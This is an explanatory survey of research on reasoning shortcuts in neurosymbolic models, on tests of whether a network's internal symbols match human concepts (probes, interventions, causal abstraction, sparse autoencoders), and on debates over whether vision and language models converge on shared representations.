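The overview uses a toy problem to compare remedies. The training data consist of two examples: pictures of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The extractor processes each picture separately and can output any digit from 0 to 9. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 assignments fit. In one of them, the extractor takes 4 for 3, 5 for 6, 3 for 1 and 2 for 4. Extra training signals reduce the number by different amounts:

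| What the system trains on | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| Sums only | 60 |
| Sums, and redrawing the pictures from the symbols | 36 |
| Sums, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 |
| Sums, and the correct symbol for the picture of a 4 | 6 |
| Sums and products | 4 |
| Sums, products and whether the first digit is greater | 1 |

The extractor can still swap the digits within each pair when it is trained on both sums and products, because 5 and 4 have the same sum and product as 4 and 5. Marconato and colleagues overlook this when they write that the two tasks together leave only the intended assignment. A third task in which order matters would settle the meanings, as would more examples of the original task. Two fives labeled 10 would fix the meaning of 5, and therefore of 4, and a 5 and a 3 labeled 8 would fix the rest.

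Labelling the symbols is the most direct remedy, and a few labels can be enough. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) notes that nine pairs of digits add up to 10, but that one labelled picture of each digit is sufficient to identify the right pair. This works if pictures of the same digit resemble one another more than they resemble other digits. In the worst case, an extractor that processes the whole input at once could learn the labelled combinations and get the others wrong, so somebody would have to label every combination. Engineers could have a large AI model do the labelling, but such models sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

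Training on several tasks avoids the need to label symbols, but each task needs its own answers. The choice of tasks also matters, as the table shows. There is no general method for finding a set of tasks that removes every shortcut.

Engineers add a second network that reconstructs the input pictures from the symbols. An extractor that gave 2s and 5s the same symbol would fail, because the second network couldn't determine which digit to draw. But the second network can still redraw the pictures when the symbols' names are swapped, so 36 assignments remain. The method suits handwritten digits better than street scenes, where a network has to separate a pedestrian from the background before it can redraw the pedestrian.

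If some shortcuts remain, the system can still assign low confidence to the symbols they affect. The BEARS method trains several extractors that all fit the labels but use their symbols as differently as possible. For example, one might treat pedestrians as red lights, while another treats red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for both symbols and high confidence for "green light", on which the extractors agree. BEARS doesn't remove any shortcuts, and it requires training five to ten networks instead of one, but it helps people identify which symbols to distrust and which to label first.

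Many systems can't represent this kind of uncertainty because they assign a probability to each symbol separately. In the exclusive-or task, suppose a system is given a picture of 1 followed by a picture of 0. If it may have swapped the names, it should give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of one half each. If it instead gives each symbol an even chance of being 0 or 1, "0, 0" and "1, 1" get a quarter each. Both have the wrong exclusive-or, so the probability of the correct answer falls from one to one half.

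These remedies have worked much better on digit data than on driving data. Researchers have tested four kinds on the driving data, including labels on the symbols, and none removed every shortcut.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Changing the rules can expose a reasoning shortcut, but two networks can differ internally even when they give the same output for every possible input. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its color, so the picture shows all of the network's outputs.

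One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed 15 images at a time, visitors picked the ones they found interesting, and the program produced variations on them. The site set no target, and the skull emerged after many generations. Kumar and colleagues gave the other network an equivalent layout with random starting weights and trained it in the standard way, by adjusting the weights little by little to reduce the error. It produced a skull effectively identical to the one from Picbreeder.

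Displaying each unit's activations as a picture showed how each network built up the skull. The Picbreeder network's patterns were symmetrical from early on, and it had separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's patterns became symmetrical only in the last layer. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it only distorted the picture.

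Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent interfere with one another. The researchers expect such a network to be worse at learning new things, even though its output is correct.

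The experiment shows that networks with very different internal structures can produce the same perfect output, but it is weak evidence about which kind of structure large models have, because it covers only three pictures and tiny networks. People chose the Picbreeder images, and people like symmetry, so it isn't surprising that the network's parts match features that people notice. But the breeding program alone doesn't explain the result. In an earlier experiment, the same kind of program had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and its networks were more bloated than the originals.

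Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of fracture in language models too. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts. But when they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. This suggests it didn't have a single procedure for adding things up. GPT-4 gets both questions right. It may have merged its procedures into one, or it may have learned enough separate ones to cover the common cases, and correct answers can't show which.

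Kumar and colleagues offered no remedy, but a follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), proposes an extra training objective that would encourage networks to develop regular representations like those in Picbreeder.

### Whether many tasks narrow the choice

Large language models learn from a huge range of tasks, which should narrow what their symbols can mean. An assignment of meanings to symbols that fits two tasks has to fit each of them, so adding a task can rule out assignments but never add any. Swapping 0 and 1 works for exclusive-or, but not for a system that also has to add. A car can treat pedestrians and red lights as the same thing, but pedestrians have names and red lights turn green, so a model that has to predict text about both would soon make mistakes if it confused them.

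Marconato and colleagues similarly argue that a model trained to match huge numbers of images with captions probably has to separate basic concepts such as color and shape. They expect this training to work somewhat like two of the remedies, labeling symbols and training on several tasks at once. But they consider it an open question whether large models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, since the theory covers systems with fixed rules.

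The tasks also have to differ in ways that separate the concepts. A thousand driving tasks that all treat pedestrians and red lights alike make the two no easier to tell apart than a single such task does.

A deeper problem is that the argument assumes a model uses the same symbols for every task. Suppose a network has one set of symbols for exclusive-or and a separate set for addition. However much addition it learns, it can still have 0 and 1 swapped in the exclusive-or set. Kumar and colleagues call this kind of split "fracture". The strength of the argument from many tasks therefore depends on how much a model reuses its symbols across tasks.

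Several recent experiments suggest that language models do reuse them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained networks to predict sequences produced by several separate processes. The networks represented each process in its own part of their activations, even when they had room to represent every combination separately. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) found that language models share representations across programming languages. It also trained a small network on artificial sequences in which the same functions appeared in every "language". The network learned to represent function and language separately. Altering its activations could switch the function, and alterations derived from other contexts worked as well as those from the same context.

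Model size may also help. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied puzzles in which a model must work out an unstated intermediate fact. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had a mechanism for finding that fact, while the 2-billion-parameter version had only a weak and noisy form of it.

However, reuse is far from complete. In the model that *Modular Arithmetic* examined, addition and subtraction used mostly different neurons. Most of the evidence for reuse also comes from tasks with a clear structure that the experimenters knew in advance.

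Language models also differ from the driving system in that they learn their rules along with their symbols, so errors in the two can cancel out. Marconato and colleagues describe a system that has to learn whether the sum of two digits is odd, answering 1 for odd and 0 for even. Its training data never pair an even first digit with an odd second one. The system could represent every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and learn to subtract the second symbol from the first. It would get every training example right, but for a 4 followed by a 7 it would answer −1. Shortcuts that involve both symbols and rules can vastly outnumber those that involve symbols alone, and labelling the symbols doesn't guarantee that the system will learn the right rule.

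Many tasks therefore constrain a model's symbols, but unevenly. The model must make the distinctions that its answers depend on, and it can still make others that people don't. The constraint is weakest where there are few examples, which is why Kumar and colleagues expect the most fracture at the frontiers of knowledge. A model could have much the same concept of a pedestrian as we do, because so many sentences depend on it, and still have an odd version of a concept that appears in only a handful of research papers.

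## How to test whether an internal symbol matches a human concept

Researchers have several ways to test whether a symbol inside a network matches a human concept. The weakest compares the inputs that activate the symbol with the inputs people would label. Stronger tests change the symbol and watch what the network does, try it on unusual cases, or teach it to a person. (Scores that compare two whole systems of representations at once don't test any particular symbol.)

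### Overlap with human labels

The simplest test treats the symbol and the concept as two sets of cases and measures how far they overlap. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, use a standard measure called the F1 score:

F1 = 2B / (2B + U + P)

Here B is the number of cases that both activate the unit and carry the human label, U is the number that only activate the unit, and P is the number that only carry the label. Perfect overlap scores 1.

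The dishwasher robot's symbol K, which tracked handles, scored 1 as a symbol for "cup" on the household's first 40 objects. After the four tea cups and two soup bowls were added, K was active for 24 cups and two bowls and missed four cups, so its score fell to 48/(48 + 2 + 4), or 0.89. Someone who saw only that number might think K was a slightly noisy cup detector, though it was wrong about all six new objects.

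Zhang and colleagues distinguish three standards that a unit can meet. It detects a concept if every case of the concept activates it, even if other things do too. It separates the concept if nothing else in the data activates it. K, for example, separated cups from bowls in the original kitchen. A unit approximates the concept if the match between them also holds in the space around the data, where there are no examples. Only approximation is much of a guide to new cases, and it is the hardest standard to check.

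A low score can also mislead, because a network may have a concept that none of its units matches. A unit that switches on when a weighted sum passes a threshold divides the space of activations with a flat boundary. If activations for other things surround those for a concept, no single unit of this kind can separate the concept, but several together can.

### Probes and their controls

To find a concept spread across many units, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from a network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe can combine them in more complicated ways.

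A powerful probe may learn the answers by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does almost as well on these, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Another control is to train the probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

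Neither control detects when a probe has learned something correlated with the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probes* with a widely used image-recognition network and 148 kinds of object. For "horse", they trained a linear probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second probe, replacing the horse pictures with 50 horseless pictures that the first probe had mistaken for horse pictures. Across all 148 objects, the ordinary probes classified 81% of new pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The second probes classified 74% correctly, despite having trained on no pictures of the object.

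A horse probe may therefore rely heavily on things like fields and fences. The two probes pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. The probes for "sink" and "toilet" scored only 0.44. Some of this similarity came from the method, because the second probe's training pictures were the first probe's mistakes. But the 74% is hard to dismiss, and it means a probe's accuracy alone can't show that an internal symbol matches a human concept.

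### The Othello network

A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong human concept, as happened with a network that plays Othello. In this game, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves, such as "E3", from 20 million games of random legal Othello play, with no information about the rules or the board. Its top choice of next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, with an error rate of 0.02%.

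Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with error rates of 20.4% to 23.1% depending on the layer, compared with 26.7% to 28.9% for a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 25% for the random network. They concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

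Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried different categories on the same network. They asked whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes could now read the board almost perfectly:

| Probe | Categories | Lowest error | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
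| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | Nanda and colleagues |

The difference arises because a disc's color is the product of two scores. The first is +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and the second is +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Their product is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of the two scores gives their product. (This is the exclusive-or problem again.) The early probes could find the empty squares but had little information about the color of the discs on the rest. About 47% of squares had discs on them, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the others at random would have been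 wrong 23.5% of the time, close to the linear probes' error rate.

"Mine" and "yours" suit the task because describing the board this way makes the rules for a legal move the same for both players. They are also ordinary human concepts, so the failed probes had shown a mismatch only with "black" and "white", not with human concepts in general. The successful nonlinear probe was misleading too, because it could work out the color by combining ownership with whose turn it was, a step the network itself may never take.

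These error rates are old and come from one eight-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested other language models and also found evidence that they represent the board.

### Changing the symbol

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers deliberately change the internal representation (an intervention) and check whether the network then behaves as they would expect if the representation matched the concept.

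Li and colleagues adjusted the Othello network's activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite color. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing moves and illegal ones. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. Those positions can't have appeared in the training data, so this is good evidence that the network uses its board representation in a general procedure for finding moves.

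Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply by adding the vector for "mine" to the activations at each layer, which reduced errors from 2.723 to 0.10. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. But the board representation doesn't explain everything the network does. Late in the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the network may also have shortcuts for nearly full boards.

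Othello has exact rules, so there is one right answer about what should change after an intervention. Interventions on language models are usually messier. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined 36 sets of questions about a model's behavior and personality. Adding a vector for a behavior often works on average, but in some cases does nothing or has the opposite effect. Braun also derived vectors for the same behavior from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector's success doesn't show that it is the model's own representation of the behavior.

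### When the map does the work

Researchers sometimes test whether a network matches a whole human algorithm instead of a single concept. In a method based on causal abstraction, they train a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. While the network processes one input, they replace the value of one variable with its value from another input, then translate the variables back into activations. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count the swap as a success.

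Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if the map can be as complex as you like. Any network can then fit any algorithm for the same task perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
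- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers.

The problem comes mostly from the second and third assumptions. Each layer still contains the whole input, so a complex enough map can calculate any variable the algorithm uses. Every output has some pattern that produces it, so the map can then choose a pattern that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map runs the algorithm, while the network only stores the input and produces the output.

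Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this problem with sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has a variable for the order of the names, which determines whether the answer is "Juana" or "Kristi". With a complex map, they got a perfect score on language models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task.

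They call the resulting choice a dilemma. A simple map may miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way, while a complex map may find an algorithm that isn't there. Several restrictions help:

- **Allow only linear maps.** In the same experiment, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability.
- **Report how complex the map has to be.** An eight-layer map fitted the largest model at every stage of training, but one- and two-layer maps fitted only later on.
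- **Test the map on new material.** When the test sentences used names that were absent from the map's training data, the learned map failed.

Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The linear restriction also assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

Linear maps can also mislead. A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one concept. Suppose a model has a unit that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but affects nothing. Another direction controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are", and its value is −0.5 for both words. A researcher who mistakes the diagonal between these two directions for a single variable would measure their sum, which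 is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". Replacing the sum in a sentence about a man with the sum for "woman" raises it by 2. Half of that increase goes to the unused unit, and the other half moves the verb direction from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model now predicts "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose between singular and plural.

They found a more realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The proposed variable was the carried 1. In 27 + 64 = 91, for example, removing the carry should give 81. Using a slightly flexible linear map, they found a variable that behaved this way when they swapped it. But when they deleted the two directions the map used, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, so it hardly seems to need them for addition. A little doubt remains because networks can sometimes make up for a missing part. It is best to do both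 experiments, since changing a symbol tests whether it can control the behavior and deleting it tests whether the behavior depends on it.

### New and unusual cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the 2025 theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They grant that a network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but they don't think every such claim explains much. In their view, an explanation is most helpful when it predicts what the network will do in untested cases.

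In one example, a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, with both matching or both differing. A child who compares the two relations should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the internal symbol that seemed to mean "same" meant at most "same face". Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found inside a language model helped predict its success on altered versions of a task. For instance, a question about whether a price falls between two numbers might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

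The choice of new cases matters more than their number. To test whether K means "cup", you need a rival meaning, such as "thing with a handle", and an object that fits only one of the two.

This also affects what counts as a mistake. According to Geiger and colleagues, a representation must carry information that the system uses, and it must be able to be wrong. When K switches on for a soup bowl with a handle, it has either misrepresented the bowl as a cup or correctly represented the handle. That case alone doesn't show which. But "handle" predicts what K does for all 46 objects, while "cup" fails for six, so "handle" is the better interpretation.

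Results from unusual cases can be hard to interpret. People disagree about odd-looking vessels, so a machine that disagrees with one person may not be wrong. A strange input can also cause an error at an earlier stage of processing, so a robot that misjudges a cup in a dark photograph may still have the right concept. And no finite set of cases can exclude every rival meaning, as Goodman's "grue" shows, though it can exclude those that anyone has reason to take seriously.

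### Teaching the concept to a person

The most demanding test is to teach the machine's concept to a person, as researchers have tried with chess grandmasters, and see whether the person can use it. A researcher might show someone objects that do and don't activate K, without naming it, then ask them to sort new objects and predict what the robot will do with them. This tests all three parts of a match, because the learner has to recognise cases, draw conclusions and extend the concept.

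A good result can have more than one explanation. The learner may have picked up a neighbouring concept of their own that gives the same answers in the lesson and the test, just as the robot did with handles. They may also have improved through practice alone, so the study needs a comparison group that sees the same objects with shuffled labels. Even a clean success shows only that a person can learn the concept. If they didn't have it before, the test has taught them a new concept instead of finding a match with an existing one. A failure is just as ambiguous, since the lesson may have been bad.

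### Features that nobody chose

Most of these tests begin with a concept the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the network's activations into many candidate features, which people then try to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues describe the standard design. Take a vector x of activations from the network. The autoencoder turns it into a longer list a, with one number for each feature, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

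a = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Va + c

The matrices W and V and the vectors b and c are learned, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d)

where d is the number of features. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that most features stay at zero for any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Another version simply keeps the k largest features and sets the rest to zero. A layer with 4,000 activations might get 100,000 features, of which 50 are active for any one word.

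People usually interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. This method reverses the overlap test and has the same weaknesses. For example, a feature whose strongest activations all come from tigers may also respond, less strongly, to cars.

The features also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across runs. Autoencoders trained with an activity penalty were more stable than those that keep only the k largest activations. So a list of features from one run is not an inventory of the model's concepts. The other 70% may still be meaningful,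 since there may be many reasonable ways to divide up the same activations, and each run may find a different one. But a feature that recurs is a better candidate for something the network itself relies on.

But a feature can recur without the network using it. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which features tracked recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on the network's computation. An autoencoder's features therefore need to be tested with the same interventions as any other candidate.

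### Locating a representation and saying what it means

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between designating a representation and interpreting it. Designating a representation means specifying which internal structure you are talking about, for example by giving its direction in the activations or the procedure that finds it. Interpreting it means explaining in human terms what distinction it encodes. Researchers can designate a representation without being able to interpret it, much as a doctor can identify a new virus before knowing what illness it causes.

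They propose to study a structure without a name in roughly this order:

1. Find a structure that recurs across many prompts and datasets.
2. Change it, and compare the effects with those of equally large changes in random directions, since almost any disturbance will alter a network's output somehow.
3. Repeat the experiment on fresh data with a fixed procedure. Someone who searches through thousands of structures and thousands of possible effects will find some striking pairs by luck.
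4. Map its relations to other structures, such as which ones lie close to it and which combine to produce it.
5. Only then ask people what it means, and see whether their answers agree.

The measured effect may not make sense to anyone. Pierucci and colleagues give the example of a structure that makes the first and fifteenth words of a text more likely to both contain the letter "a". A researcher could measure this effect precisely and still have no idea why a model would produce it.

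Biologists already work this way with animal communication. Researchers describe the structure of sperm whale calls in terms of rhythm, tempo and ornamentation, although they still don't know what most of the calls are for. Researchers studying a neural network have a further advantage because they can change its internal structure directly and run the same input again.

The last step, naming the structure, is the hardest because people may not think of the right idea, even if an ordinary word would do. After the 2022 experiments, the Othello network seemed to represent the board in a code that no simple reading in terms of black and white could capture. A year later, researchers found that the words "mine" and "yours" described it well.

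## Whether neural networks and people group things alike

Researchers can also compare two systems by checking whether both treat the same things as similar. A network might place cups near bowls and far from dogs, and a second network or a person might do the same. This method doesn't require researchers to pick out a particular symbol or guess in advance what a network represents. However, the similarity scores are easy to inflate, and correcting them has weakened the evidence that networks are coming to group things alike.

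### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects outside. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a network that learns from enough of either should recover a model of the world that produced them. They expected this partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They also argued that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that training favours simple ones.

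They compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented pictures more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, giving pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the captions to the language models. For each item i, they listed its k nearest neighbours in each model, A(i) and B(i), and averaged the share that the two lists had in common over all n items:

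score = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here |A(i) ∩ B(i)| is the number of items on both lists. If a mug's three nearest neighbours are a tea cup, a bowl and a jug in one model, and a tea cup, a kettle and a saucer in the other, the mug scores 1/3.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. But the score reached only 0.16, meaning that on average the two models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or real disagreement. Phillip Isola, their senior author, says in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half of the field finds the hypothesis that models converge obvious and the other half obviously wrong.

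### How a network's size inflates its score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even if the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks are usually more capable too, so the rise can look like convergence.

One cause is width, the number d of activations that represent each item. Suppose X is a table with one row of activations for each of n items from one network, and Y is the same for another network, with each column's average subtracted. A standard measure of how well the two overall layouts agree is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

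CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when pairs of items that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

Chance raises CKA above zero even when X and Y hold unrelated random numbers, because each of the d² entries of XᵀY is slightly off zero and their squares add up. Gröger and colleagues prove that the resulting chance score is of order d/n. For independent random numbers with the same spread, it is about d/(n + d). Two very wide tables of random numbers look alike because, in each table, every item is about equally unlike every other.

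Unlike the previous measure, the shared-neighbour score has a chance level that doesn't depend on the networks' width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n items. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, each neighbour on one list has a 10/1,023 chance of being on the other if the lists are unrelated. The two lists should then share about 0.1 items on average, which is a score of about 0.01.

| Activations per item | CKA by chance, 1,024 items | Shared neighbours by chance, 1,024 items |
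|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the best score will tend to be higher for the deeper networks by chance alone.

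Activations in real networks are not independent random numbers, so Gröger and colleagues measure the chance score instead of calculating it. They shuffle the captions, so that a picture of a cup might go with a sentence about a volcano, and compute the score again. After a few hundred shuffles they take the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

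corrected score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

For example, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.82 becomes 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. To correct for depth, the method repeats the whole search after each shuffle and compares the best real score with the best shuffled scores.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures as the original work. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and it fell to −0.01 for a version of CKA with a built-in correction for small samples. The correlation for shared neighbours hardly changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Every pair of models still agreed more than chance on both kinds of measure, but the growth of overall agreement with scale largely disappeared.

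Networks still agree on which items are near each other, but not on how near they are. Gröger and colleagues found that most pairs of models agreed no better than chance on a measure that depends on exact distances between close neighbours. They therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They consider this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same overall layout would also have the same neighbourhoods.

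The contrast between local and global agreement is complicated by a difference between the two measures in addition to scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that neighbour lists record relations, while CKA depends on distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by the whole set of agreement tests they pass, rather than by a single score.

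### How local the neighbourhoods are

With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a lorry because the collection has nothing closer. Two models can agree on the lorry without agreeing on anything finer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the comparison with larger collections in *Back into Plato's Cave*. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million pictures, the score for overlap between a vision model's and a language model's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With millions of pictures available, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

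The measure doesn't seem to be at fault. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language also stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of each collection, whatever its size. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so in their view the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found was already coarse.

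A caption leaves out much of what a picture shows, so some of the disagreement between vision and language models might come from missing information. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased agreement at first, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models. The disagreement also extends beyond fine details. In ranking the similarities between pictures, vision and language models reached 77–85% of the agreement between two vision models within a single class of object, but only 51–58% across all the pictures.

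### Relations without a world

Several philosophical critics accept the measurements but reject the conclusion about reality. *Reality and Practice* objects that the measures record only how a network relates its inputs to one another. The mathematics doesn't show that these relations belong to the world rather than to the people who produced the data.

Huh and colleagues' own derivation makes the objection easier to see. They show that, in an idealised world, a common type of learner ends up with a similarity between a and b that equals, up to a constant,

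log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Suppose cups appear in 10% of kitchen photographs, saucers in 5%, and both in 4%. Chance would put them together in 0.5%, so the ratio is 8 and the similarity, using logarithms to base 2, is 3. In a country where people own just as many cups and saucers but never set one on the other, the two might meet only by chance, and the similarity would be 0. The crockery is the same in both countries, and the difference comes from how people lay a table.

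*Reality and Practice* draws on Wittgenstein's later work to argue that networks converge on a changing system of human use. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that different models share structure, but sees no good reason for the Platonic explanation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* adds that some of the agreement could be due to chance correlations, and that supporting a stronger hypothesis would require examining what the representations do in a task.

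As evidence, Huh and colleagues cite networks that learned only which colors occur together, from either pictures or text, and recovered roughly the layout of colors that people perceive. They concede that their derivation holds only if every kind of data captures everything about the world. Text and pictures don't meet that condition, since a sentence can't fully convey a solar eclipse and a photograph can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

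For the narrower matter of whether an AI's concepts match ours, the critics' reading is the more encouraging one. A network that converged on human practice would be converging on the source of many human concepts, whereas one that converged on reality might leave our concepts behind. (The case for shared training data as the cause is similar.)

### Choosing the odd one out

Two networks can agree with each other and both disagree with people, so researchers also need human judgements. In a common task, a person sees three pictures, such as a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, and chooses the one least like the other two. To get a network's answer, researchers find the two pictures it represents most similarly and treat the third as its choice. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. People disagree with one another, so no network could match every choice, and *Human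 alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives the highest achievable accuracy as about 67%.

The largest study of this kind on language models is by Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from the models on 1,854 everyday objects, then looked for a small set of dimensions that would account for the choices. Xinhua (2025) reports that they arrived at 66 dimensions, which correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories of object. Models that take pictures as well as text made choices more like people's than the others did. (People have made a similar number of judgements about the same objects. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes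 a set of 4.7 million from 12,340 participants, called THINGS.)

These 66 dimensions summarise how the models answer, and a model could have learned from text how people sort things without organising its own processing that way. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the activations instead. They gave Llama 3 70B a written description of each object, preceded by examples of descriptions paired with words, and compared the resulting vectors. These predicted 52.4% of the human choices in THINGS, compared with 43.5% for FastText, an older system with one fixed vector per word. Llama's score is a little over halfway from guessing to the ceiling. That is a good result given that the model read descriptions while the people saw pictures, but it still disagreed with people on many choices.

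### Retraining networks to sort as people do

Vision models sometimes group things differently from people. Asked to pick the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat. The models rely more on features like background color and texture, according to *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of a project called AligNet.

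The project retrained vision models on human judgements. THINGS has too few pictures to do this directly, since a large model would learn those pictures and forget much of what it knew. The researchers worked in three steps:

1. They froze a strong vision model and trained a small adapter on top of it to predict the human choices in THINGS. This "teacher" got 61.7% right.
2. They used the teacher to produce millions of human-like judgements about a much larger set of pictures.
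3. They trained other vision models on these judgements.

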